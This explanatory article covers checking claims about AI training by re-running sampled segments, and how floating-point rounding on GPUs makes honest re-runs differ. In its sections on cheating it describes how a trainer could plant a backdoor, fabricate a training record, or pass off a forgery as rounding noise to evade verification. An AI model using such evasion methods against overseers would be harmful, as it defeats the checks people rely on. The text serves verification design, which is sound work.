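# Floating-point nondeterminism and the cost of verifying AI training by re-running it

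## Checking a training run by running parts of it again

Re-execution is a method for checking claims about how someone trained an AI model. The trainer saves the model's state at intervals and keeps the records needed to repeat the training. A second party, the verifier, loads a saved state, repeats the recorded computation from there, and compares the result with the next saved state. The verifier only has to repeat enough randomly chosen segments of the run to probably detect a false record.

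Customers have reason to want such a check because a company that trains a model for them could cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of an education start-up that pays a service to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to its own data. The service could slip in examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that certain inputs set off), or stop early and bill for the full job. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed re-execution as one part of a system through which rival states could check each other's large training runs, much as international inspectors check the use of nuclear material.

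A weakness of this method is that two runs of the same training often differ in their last bits, even when both are done honestly. This happens because computers round the results of arithmetic and different machines add the same numbers in different orders. Engineers have tried four remedies: forcing identical arithmetic on every machine, reconstructing the trainer's rounding afterwards, having the trainer record its rounding decisions, and accepting results that are close enough.

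### What a training run consists of

A neural network can be treated here as a long list of numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights and improves them in many small steps. In each step, the computer runs the network on a batch of examples and measures how wrong the output is. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if each weight were increased slightly. An update rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Most optimizers also store information from earlier steps, called the optimizer state. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, so its state takes up twice as much space as the weights.

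A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state at a given step, and a segment is the run of steps between two checkpoints. Developers already save checkpoints so they can resume training after a crash. To repeat a segment, the verifier also needs the training code, its settings, the exact batches in their order, and the seed, which is the number the software uses to generate all its pseudorandom choices. Shavit calls this information, together with the checkpoints, a training transcript.

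GPUs, processors that run thousands of small threads at once, do the arithmetic. Each program launched on a GPU is called a kernel. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and a single training step launches many kernels in sequence.

### Committing first, sampling afterwards

Shavit gives four reasons not to repeat the whole training run. The re-run would cost as much as the original. The trainer would not want to reveal its data, weights and settings. Hardware noise would make the two runs diverge. The trainer might also have prepared a false transcript that leads to the same weights. On cost, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government repeating every run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

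Sampling reduces the computation needed for verification, but it works only if the trainer cannot alter the record after learning where the verifier will look. The trainer can be held to the original record with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Even if two files differ by only one bit, their hashes look unrelated. By publishing the hash of a checkpoint, the trainer commits to its contents without revealing them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the weights and Adam state of a model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 seconds. That is fast enough to do at every checkpoint, but too slow to do after every training step.

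The verifier then picks segments at random to check. If the trainer never computed a fraction *s* of the segments and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SciCheck* that checking 29 segments is enough to catch a run with 10% fabricated segments 95% of the time. They also tested the method on small networks of up to half a million parameters, checking ten segments per run. Forgers who had skipped a tenth of the training escaped detection in 31–49% of cases, depending on the type of network, compared with the formula's maximum of about 35%. Those who had skipped three tenths escaped in 2–4% of cases, and those who had skipped half were always caught.

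The formula measures how much of a run a trainer can fake, but sampling offers little protection against a small, well-placed change. If a trainer plants a backdoor by tampering with one segment out of 1,024, a sample of 29 has only a 2.8% chance of including it. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the verifier announces its draws gradually during training, the trainer can fabricate freely after the last one. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, avoid this by having the trainer commit to the entire run before anyone draws the segments.

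### From 1,024 checkpoints to one operation

A Merkle tree condenses many hashes into one. The trainer hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With 1,024 checkpoints, the first round of pairing leaves 512 hashes, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves the root. Publishing this 32-byte root commits the trainer to every checkpoint. To prove that a checkpoint belongs to the tree, the trainer supplies it with the ten other hashes needed to recompute the root, one from each round. The verifier recomputes the root and checks that it matches the published one.

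The same tree helps to settle disputes. Suppose an auditor repeats an entire run and gets a different root, and a judge who cannot train models has to decide between the auditor and the trainer. Srivastava and colleagues adapt the verification game, a procedure from blockchain research, for such disputes. Both parties started from the same weights and finished with different ones, so there must be a first checkpoint at which their records differ. Say the run has 1,024 checkpoints and this is number 700. The parties' hashes for checkpoints 1 to 512 match, so the first difference lies between 513 and 1,024. Their hashes for 513 to 768 differ, so it lies in that range. Each further comparison halves the range, and the tenth shows that the parties agree on 699 and disagree on 700. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of checkpoints, so a million checkpoints would need only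 twenty.

If the trainer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, both parties now repeat those 100 steps, hash the state after each one, and find the disputed step in at most seven more halvings. Arun and colleagues found halving unnecessary in practice, because with fewer than 100 hashes at each level it is quicker to send them all at once and look for the first mismatch. Their method saves checkpoints coarsely at first and more finely inside the disputed stretch. During a dispute, each party repeats less than 6% of its training with 20 checkpoints per level and less than 1.1% with 100, though more checkpoints need more storage.

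Re-running even one step of a large model takes a judge a lot of computation, so Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further. They write the step as a graph of operations, such as a matrix multiplication or the update of one block of weights, and have both parties hash each operation's inputs and outputs. The judge then examines the first operation where the hashes differ. If the parties disagree about which operation belongs there, the judge checks the client's specification of the model. If they disagree about an input, the judge traces it back to the checkpoint or earlier operation it came from. The judge has to compute something only if they disagree about an output, and then runs just that operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

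This gives a strong guarantee as long as at least one party is honest and honest parties get bit-for-bit identical results on whatever machines they use. If every party lies, the judge exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining liar's result.

### What a state would have to prove

In an agreement between states, the trainer may be a government with ample money and a strong motive to forge its training record. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's task into checking two properties of the trainer's declaration, using terms from Choi and colleagues. A declaration is faithful if running the declared training produces the claimed results. It is unique if in practice nobody could have produced a faithful declaration without doing that training. Re-running sampled segments tests whether a declaration is faithful but does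 little to show that it is unique.

A trainer could cheat in ways that re-running parts of a training run may not detect. The simplest is to present the finished model's weights as the random starting point and claim that no training took place, so there is nothing to re-run and no check fails. A trainer could also join the records of two different runs. The forgery would then be visible only at the point where they meet, which a random sample would probably miss. Or the trainer could submit "training" code that only copies finished weights from a data file, in which case re-running the code would reproduce the weights exactly.

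To exclude such tricks, Baker and colleagues add constraints on what counts as an acceptable run. The starting weights must come from a seed that the verifier can check. The order of the data must be verifiably random, which defeats any forgery that relies on a carefully chosen order of examples. Each checkpoint should show the slight over-familiarity with recent training data that Choi and colleagues observed in language models, and this test takes little enough computing to apply to every segment. An inventory of the trainer's chips and their declared uses can also limit the computing left over for a forgery. Nobody has shown that these constraints are sufficient, and a random data order is impossible where the model generates its own training data as it goes, as in online reinforcement learning. Uniqueness is therefore still an open security problem, and better arithmetic will not solve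 it because rounding matters for faithfulness, not uniqueness.

Verification by re-running must also protect the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to check that known chips are not being used in a forbidden large training run. The operator of a data center keeps a registry of training transcripts, and the verifier re-runs small segments in a data center that both sides trust not to leak anything. Ideally, only the verdict leaves that facility. If the confirmed workloads account for nearly all the chips' time, too little remains for a forbidden run. In Shavit's similar, earlier design, the trainer first hands over only hashes of the files, and later brings the files into a cluster with no outside connections, where they must match those hashes.

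In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of partial re-running as medium. They estimated that it would take one to five years to develop, and that the trusted data center would take one to six. They acknowledge that the politics would be difficult, since the code and weights in question could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They add that a trusted data center may need newly designed chips. The re-run would then use different hardware from the original, which is the hardest case for getting matching bits.

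### The adversary who fears being caught

A check that misses some cheating can still be useful, depending on who might cheat. Cryptographers used to design for two kinds of opponent, one who follows the rules but snoops and one who may break the rules in any way. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) described a third kind, who is willing to cheat but only if it expects to get away with it. They thought such opponents were typical of business, politics and diplomacy. They measure protection against them by a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest side must detect cheating with probability at least ε × *p*. The ε needed to deter cheating depends on what the adversary stands to gain and lose.

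Both Shavit and Choi et al. assume a trainer of this kind, and that assumption makes sampling defensible. A 95% chance of exposure should deter a state from faking a tenth of a declared run, but a 2.8% chance would hardly deter anybody from planting a backdoor. Spot checks therefore suit rules about the scale of training much better than rules about its fine details.

Deterrence also requires that a failed check count as evidence of cheating, but rounding differences can make honest runs fail. A hash comparison shows only whether two results are identical, so an honest re-run that differs from the original in the last bit of one weight fails just as a forgery would. The dispute search has the same problem. If two honest parties use different GPUs, it will find the first step at which their rounding diverged and treat it as the point where one of them cheated. A judge who repeats the operation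 on a third machine may agree with neither. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that without some control over these differences the verification game will "always fail".

The verifier can compare the weights themselves and ignore small differences, but then it has to tell rounding from tampering, which Su and colleagues count among the main obstacles to auditing across different types of chip. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) describes how unexplained rounding differences give a cheat plausible deniability in agreements between rivals. Cankaya's experiments involve running finished models, but the same problem applies to training. A trainer confronted with a mismatch can blame the chips, and a verifier that has seen honest trainers produce the same mismatch cannot show otherwise.

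## Why the order of additions changes the result

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, so machines that add the same numbers in different orders round different intermediate totals and can get different sums. If re-running the training gives a result that doesn't match the original, a trainer who blames the chips may therefore be telling the truth.

### How a computer stores and rounds a number

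A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2, with a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) gives the example of −192, which equals −1 × 2^7 × 1.5. The computer stores the minus sign, the exponent 7 and the fraction .5. It leaves out the 1 before the point because every normal number in base 2 begins with a 1. A format with 23 mantissa bits therefore has 24 bits of precision.

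AI training uses several formats, which trade precision against range and memory. The precisions and ranges below come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025). The last column gives the unit roundoff *u*, the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Unit roundoff *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
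| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^−24 (0.000006%) |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^−8 (0.4%) |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2^−11 (0.05%) |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2^−4 (6%) |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2^−3 (12.5%) |

The gap between neighboring numbers is the unit in the last place, or ulp, and it doubles each time the exponent rises by one. FP16 numbers between 1 and 2 lie about 0.001 apart, while those above 32,768 lie 32 apart. When an exact result falls into a gap, the computer has to pick a neighbor. Under IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all mainstream computers follow, the usual choice is the nearest one. In a tie, the computer takes the neighbor whose last bit is 0. The error is then at most half an ulp, so for a single addition

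fl(*a* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*)(1 + *δ*), with |*δ*| ≤ *u*,

where fl means the result the computer returns, provided it does not exceed the format's largest number.

Longer sums accumulate more of these errors. If a program adds *n* numbers one after another, the first number goes through *n* − 1 additions and is multiplied by a factor of (1 + *δ*) at each. Since (1 + *u*)^*n* is at most 1/(1 − *nu*) when *nu* is below 1, the product of *n* such factors differs from 1 by at most *nu*/(1 − *nu*). The error in the total is therefore at most *nu*/(1 − *nu*) times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 4,096 terms in FP32, this factor is about 0.00024. In BF16, *nu* would be 16, so the bound would not apply. GPUs normally keep running totals in FP32 even when they multiply BF16 numbers.

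Actual errors are usually far below this worst-case limit, because roundings up and down largely cancel. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of random numbers and added them again in 64-bit precision. With a million numbers, the reported totals changed by at most about 4 × 10^−13, while the worst-case limit is nearly 10^−4. A verifier who accepted every difference within that limit would let a forger change results by far more than reordering normally does.

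### One sum, two answers

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16 with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives exactly 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first leads to a different result. Their exact sum is −65,503, but the nearest FP16 numbers are −65,504 and −65,472, so the computer rounds to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

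Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The result depends on how the additions are grouped, but not on the order of the two inputs to a single addition, because *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* round the same way.

The worst-case formula limits the rounding error relative to the combined sizes of the terms, which here add up to 131,009. An error of 1 is tiny by that measure, but because the large terms cancel, it is as large as the result itself. Gradients can have the same problem because they add up positive and negative contributions from many examples.

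### How a GPU arranges a sum

A tree can represent how a sum is grouped, with the numbers as leaves and an addition at every fork. Any tree over *n* numbers contains *n* − 1 additions, but some trees allow more of them to happen at once. Adding 4,096 numbers one by one takes 4,095 sequential steps. A balanced tree adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 12 rounds. It also tends to be more accurate, since each number passes through only 12 roundings.

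GPUs build such trees in three levels, which *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each thread first adds the numbers in its registers, a small private memory. The threads of a warp, a group of 32 that run together on NVIDIA GPUs, then exchange and add their totals. Finally, the warps of a block, which can hold up to 1,024 threads, combine their totals through shared memory.

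Suppose a kernel has to add 256 numbers. It could use one warp, with each thread adding eight numbers in sequence, and then reduce the 32 totals to one in five rounds of exchanges. Or it could use two warps, with each thread adding four numbers, and combine the two warps' totals at the end. The fifth number joins the running total of the first four if there is one warp, but starts a new total in another thread if there are two. Both versions perform 255 additions on the same numbers, but they round different intermediate totals.

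Changing the number of threads, how many numbers each thread handles or the number of warps can change the order of additions, and therefore the result. Yang and colleagues show that two kernels return the same bits if their summation trees match, even if the two inputs to some additions are swapped.

### Which settings change the tree

Programmers rarely choose these settings for their effect on rounding. They often leave the choice to an autotuner, a program that times many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. The fastest version may differ between machines, so a verifier needs to know which settings affect the arithmetic.

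One such setting is the size of a tile, the piece of a matrix that a block handles at a time. Its effect depends on the operation. If a kernel simply adds up a long row in pieces, using larger tiles changes how the numbers are grouped. Yang and colleagues ran 16 reduction kernels in 2,304 configurations and got 81 distinct results, about five per kernel.

Matrix multiplication on tensor cores, the GPU's units for multiplying small blocks of matrices, behaves differently because changing the tile size doesn't regroup the products being added. Each number in the output is the sum of *K* products, where *K* is the length of the dimension that the two input matrices share. The tile's height and width determine which thread computes each output number, but every output number has its own running total. The tile's depth determines how many of the *K* products the kernel handles in each loop iteration,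 and the running total carries over to the next iteration. In the same experiments, 6,304 configurations of an FP16 matrix multiplication all returned identical bytes.

Tile size also affects the result in attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier parts of a text. The kernel processes the text in blocks and keeps a running output scaled to the highest score so far. At each new block, it rescales that output before adding to it. The scale factors would cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point each block boundary adds a rounding. A text of 4,096 tokens has 32 blocks of 128 tokens or 64 blocks of 64, so the smaller block size adds more roundings. Yang and colleagues found 266 distinct results among 2,720 configurations of one attention kernel.

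A matrix multiplication does change its tree when the library splits the sum itself. When the output has so few tiles that most of the GPU would sit idle, the library can divide the *K* products among several blocks, a technique called split-K. Yang and colleagues found that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, split a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192 on a GB300 GPU. Three blocks each run a chain of 12 steps, adding 16 products per step, and another kernel adds the three totals. Without the split, the tensor core would add all the products in a single chain of 36 steps.

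The researchers found where the sum was split into parts by using numbers much like those in the FP16 example. They filled a row with zeros except for a tiny number at the start and an adjacent pair, 1,024 and −1,024, which they placed at different positions further along. When the pair began within the first part, adding 1,024 rounded away the tiny number and the total was 0. When the whole pair was in a later part, it canceled there and the tiny number remained in the total.

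When a kernel splits a sum into parts, the result also depends on whether it rounds each part to 16 bits before the final addition. Some kernels merge the parts by atomic addition, in whatever order they arrive. Whether cuBLAS splits a sum, and into how many parts, depends on the matrix shape, the GPU and the library version. A verifier can therefore run the same training code on the same data and still group or order the additions differently.

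Pipeline depth, by contrast, affects only speed. It sets how many loop iterations ahead the kernel fetches data. A deeper pipeline fetches numbers from memory earlier, but the kernel still adds each number to the same running total in the same order.

### What happens inside a tensor core

Different chips may return different bits even when they run identical software. Cankaya explains that software can chain tensor-core instructions but cannot change how the chip adds numbers within a single instruction. Chipmakers do not publish the details of this arithmetic, so researchers have worked them out by feeding the chips carefully chosen inputs.

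Khattak and Mikaitis found that when an A100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU from 2020, multiplies FP16 numbers, its tensor core adds eight products and the running total in one operation. It first computes the products exactly. It then finds the largest exponent among the nine numbers and shifts the other numbers to match it, keeping 24 bits after the binary point and dropping the rest without rounding. Finally, it adds the aligned numbers as integers and converts the sum to FP32, again dropping surplus bits without rounding.

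The result depends on which numbers share a group of nine, because the largest one determines how much of the others is kept. The order within a group has no effect, because the chip adds the numbers as integers. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (2023) reports an A100 experiment in which adding eight products, each equal to 1, to a running total of 33,554,430 gave 33,554,436. Raising the running total by 2, to 33,554,432, lowered the answer to 33,554,432. The new running total is 2^25, so its exponent is one higher. This raises the smallest amount the tensor core can keep from 1 to 2, and all eight ones are lost.

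Other chips use groups of different sizes and keep different numbers of bits. Badash and colleagues show the effect with a sum of four FP16 products: 65,504 × 1, 1 × 0.001, −65,504 × 1 and 1 × 0.001. The exact answer is about 0.002. The table shows what each chip should return, calculated from Khattak and Mikaitis's measurements of NVIDIA chips and the measurements of AMD chips in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026).

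| GPU | FP16 products added at once | Bits kept after the point | Calculated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100 and L40S | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | 25 | 0.00195 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | 0.00200 |

The number 65,504 has an exponent of 15, so the smallest amount an A100 can keep when adding to it is 2^(15 − 24) = 2^−9, or about 0.002. Both small products are below that limit and are dropped. An H100 keeps one more bit, which lowers the limit to 2^−10, just under 0.001. Each small product is kept as 2^−10, and the two add up to 0.00195.

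Badash and colleagues report a result of 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The A100 value is hard to reconcile with Khattak and Mikaitis's finding that the two chips treat FP16 identically, and with Badash and colleagues' own finding that the L40S's generation follows the A100's design. The expected result on an H100 is 0.0020, so the value may have come from a different chip.

Keeping every bit would remove such differences between chips, but it would take more silicon area and power. PyTorch's *Some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains that both depend strongly on the precision of a multiply-and-add circuit's additions. Manufacturers have cut this precision most for FP8. The H100's native FP8 instructions keep only 13 bits after the point, while the newer B200 keeps 25.

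Differences between manufacturers go beyond the number of bits. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed nine algorithms in *MMA-Sim* to reproduce the matrix instructions of ten GPU generations, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD. AMD's MI100 adds four FP16 products exactly and rounds to the nearest number, whereas its successor adds them in pairs. For 16-bit inputs, the MI300 rounds asymmetrically, which can bias results in one direction. Khattak and colleagues conclude that identical results across such devices "cannot be achieved by software control".

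### Fused operations, tiny numbers and approximate functions

Some differences have causes other than the order of additions. One is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes *a* × *b* + *c* and rounds once at the end. Separate multiply and add instructions round the product and then the sum. NVIDIA gives an FP32 example in which *a* and *b* are both 1 + 2^−23 and *c* is −(1 + 2^−22). The exact product is 1 + 2^−22 + 2^−46. Rounding it removes the last term, so separate instructions return 0, while the fused instruction returns 2^−46. Both results comply with IEEE 754.

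The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip, usually decides whether to fuse operations. In one attention kernel, Cankaya found that NVIDIA's compiler had fused the rescaling of a running total with the addition that followed it, even though they came from different functions in the source code. Two parties who compile the same source with different compiler versions may therefore get different roundings.

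Very small numbers can also cause mismatches, because hardware and compiler settings differ in how they handle them. The smallest normal FP16 number is 2^−14, or about 0.00006. Below it, FP16 can represent subnormal numbers, which have no leading 1 and lose precision as they approach zero. Some hardware replaces them with zero to reduce computation. AMD's MI210 and MI250 do this to FP16 inputs, while the older MI100 keeps them. Xie and colleagues cite earlier reports that losing these small values made training less accurate. On NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary FP32 arithmetic keeps subnormals by default, but a compiler option for faster code sets them to zero and also makes division and square roots less exact.

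Exponentials and trigonometric functions vary too, because it is difficult to guarantee the nearest result for every input. Most software libraries guarantee only that the error will stay within a few ulps, so two libraries can give different answers. NVIDIA GPUs also have special units that use lookup tables to approximate exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots. Cankaya found that these units return the same answer every time, but that the answer can be up to 2 ulps from the correctly rounded one. The tables differ between chip designs, so a verifier using a different GPU design may get a different value from a single operation, before any summing begins.

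### Why integers escape the problem

Integer addition needs no rounding, so as long as every total fits into the available bits, any order gives the same answer.

GPUs can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in a 32-bit total. The largest possible product is −128 × −128 = 16,384, and the largest 32-bit total is 2,147,483,647, so 131,071 products always fit. The longest sum in the layers that Yang and colleagues took from 16 open-weight models had 33,792 terms, about a quarter of that limit. If a total does overflow, some instructions wrap around to a wrong number. Others stop at the largest number, and stopping there makes the order of additions matter again.

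Exact integer sums do not make the whole calculation exact, because the original numbers must first be converted to integers. This conversion does not depend on the order of the additions, since each number can be converted separately, by a fixed rule, before the summing starts. The Ozaki scheme keeps more precision by splitting each floating-point number into several 8-bit integers and multiplying the pieces exactly. According to Yang and colleagues, it takes several times as much computation as an ordinary matrix multiplication.

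## Determinism, invariance and reproducibility told apart

Two honest runs can add the same numbers in different orders because threads finish in a different sequence, one run processes more examples at once, the trainer used more GPUs than the verifier, or the verifier uses a different chip. People tend to call all of this nondeterminism. A verifier has to tell the cases apart because good records are enough for some, while others require changing the arithmetic.

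### Four properties

Run-to-run determinism means that the same program, run on the same machine with the same inputs, returns the same bits every time. Most matrix multiplication kernels have this property. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times and returned identical results.

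Batch invariance means that the result for one example does not depend on how many others the GPU processes with it. Matrix multiplication kernels are usually not batch-invariant. In another test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Both calculations were repeatable, but their results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is so large because each result is a sum of 4,096 products, some close to a million in size, that mostly cancel out. For a single row, the library may split the sum, choose a smaller tensor-core instruction or avoid tensor cores, and each of these choices can regroup the additions.

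Layout invariance means that the result does not depend on how the trainer divides the model and data among GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee it. Under tensor parallelism, a common way to split a large model, each GPU holds a slice of every big weight matrix. In some layers this splits individual sums across GPUs, so each GPU computes a subtotal and the GPUs then add the subtotals together. Changing the number of GPUs regroups those additions, which can change the result.

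*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by running language models on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with three batch sizes each. With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers to the same math problem in the 12 set-ups. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different answers to 7.87. With these kernels, batch size no longer changed the answers on one or two GPUs, but the answers still differed between one GPU and two. On four or eight GPUs, batch size still made a difference, because larger groups can combine their subtotals in several ways, while two GPUs can add theirs in only one.

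Zhang and colleagues then fixed a single binary tree for the whole sum. One GPU computes the entire tree, two GPUs compute half each and add the halves at the top, and four compute a quarter each. All 12 set-ups gave the same answer, with identical probabilities. But the chip's matrix units compute the small sums at the leaves of the tree, and those units differ between chip designs. The method therefore provides layout invariance but does not ensure that another type of GPU returns the same bits.

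Cross-hardware reproducibility means that different kinds of chip return the same bits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's own matrix kernels add in different orders on the A100, L40S and H100. Its replacement kernels derive the order from the shape of the matrices alone, and their results matched on all three chips in every test. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step, bit for bit, on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or a CPU.

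These properties don't form a strict hierarchy. A kernel whose order of additions depends on the matrix shape could give the same result on different chips but a different result when the batch grows, because the batch size is part of the shape.

A label such as "batch-invariant" also needs testing for each model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B and the same attention software, results matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in 5 of 384 comparisons between processing a text all at once and processing it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Qin and colleagues built an engine that chooses its kernels by model and hardware, never by the current workload, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons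 on seven models.

### Are GPUs inherently nondeterministic?

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) call GPUs and similar chips "fundamentally nondeterministic by design" in *TAO*, which describes a system that accepts neural network outputs within error bounds. They argue that manufacturers' kernels reorder sums, and that thread scheduling and atomic additions vary from run to run. So even one GPU may give slightly different outputs when it repeats a calculation. They add that fixing the choice of kernels does not solve the problem, because parallel execution still reorders operations.

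Atomic addition is the clearest example of nondeterminism. Suppose 100 groups of threads each add one number to the same total in memory. Atomic addition guarantees that every number gets added, but the order depends on when each group finishes. Cankaya lists reasons that order changes: some threads wait for data from memory, the cache holds different contents, and the chip slows its clock when it gets hot. Nobody can record these conditions well enough to repeat them.

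Threads can finish in any order without affecting the result if the kernel doesn't add their numbers as they arrive. It can instead store the numbers in fixed places and add them in a fixed sequence once all are there, or make each group of threads wait its turn. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass of a language model, which computes its output, typically contains no atomic additions, the kind that add numbers as they arrive. With large batches, each core can compute a complete sum by itself, and where a sum must be split, libraries can combine the parts in order with little slowdown.

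If the forward pass is repeatable, something else must explain why commercial language models give varying answers even at temperature 0, where they always choose the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City".

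The cause was the batch size, which is the number of examples the GPU processes together. It depends on how many other people are using the server, because the server groups requests that arrive at about the same time. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is good evidence that batch size was the cause, because those kernels fix how each sum is grouped but don't control when threads run.

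Keeping the grouping fixed takes some care in attention, where the sum runs over all earlier tokens. The usual kernel divides the tokens evenly into as many parts as it needs to keep the whole GPU busy, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 under one load and into a different number under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232 under any load.

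Cankaya asked whether ordinary software would give repeatable results if the batch size and other settings stayed the same. Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program, on rented NVIDIA GPUs with no special settings for determinism. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the models' output probabilities and some internal numbers between runs. Every run was fed the same tokens so that an early difference in wording could not affect later results.

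Repeated runs matched bit for bit when five things stayed the same: the GPU model, the software versions, the number format with its kernel, the number of GPUs sharing each layer, and the batch size. Two A100s from different cloud companies, in different casings, produced identical bits, so the individual card did not matter. The content of the other examples in a batch did not matter either. Spreading a model's layers over one, two or four GPUs in sequence also changed nothing, because the GPUs only pass finished results along. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 had no effect on an A100, but going from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal numbers by 1–5%.

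The exceptions came from models whose weights were compressed to small integers. Qwen3-8B in one such format gave repeatable results with vLLM's usual kernel, but results varied when Cankaya turned that kernel off and vLLM fell back on another, whose source code contains atomic additions. Results also varied for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has 4-bit weights, and Cankaya traced this to the step that converts the weights back to floating-point numbers.

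Other software can still make results vary between runs. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's GH200, repeating a calculation within the same process gave identical bits at only 30% of text positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode didn't help. The cause was the attention kernel in cuDNN, an NVIDIA library. Disabling the kernel made all positions match, even between machines, without slowing text generation.

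In these cases the variation came from particular kernels, and replacing them removed it, so the word "inherently" is too strong. Yao and colleagues are right that outputs differ between chip models and that some production kernels vary on a single chip. A verifier should run its own calculation twice before blaming the trainer for a mismatch.

### What is different about training

Cankaya tested only inference, which means running finished models. A training step also runs a backward pass and sums gradients across GPUs, and an error in the last bit of a weight becomes part of the input to the next step.

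Atomic additions are much more common in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. In the forward pass of attention, one block of threads can compute a token's output by itself. In the backward pass, a block usually takes a group of earlier tokens and computes their contribution to the gradients of many later ones, so several blocks have to add to the same gradient. *DASH* (2026) reports that the default kernel does this by atomic addition, so the bits change from run to run. It also reports that companies increasingly train with deterministic kernels, even though they are slower.

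*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, treats determinism and batch invariance as separate goals and describes how its developers achieved both. For the attention gradients, they gave each of the GPU's processor cores its own buffer, then added the buffers in a fixed order. One small matrix multiplication had too few outputs to keep the whole GPU busy unless they split its sums, so they stored the partial sums separately and combined them in a second kernel.

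Batch invariance is less useful for gradients than for inference outputs. During inference, each example has its own result, so adding GPUs only changes how many examples each one handles. During training, the gradient of a weight is a sum over all examples in the batch. Even if each example's contribution is bitwise identical between runs, the total depends on how the GPUs divide the examples and the order in which they add their subtotals.

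Donaghy and colleagues fixed this order at three levels. Each GPU adds the gradients from its small batches one after another. The eight GPUs in a machine then add their totals in a set sequence, and the machines combine theirs in pairs, so four machines would compute (1 + 2) + (3 + 4). An auditor with a record of how the original cluster arranged the sum can do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn on a single device, add the results in the same order and get the same gradient.

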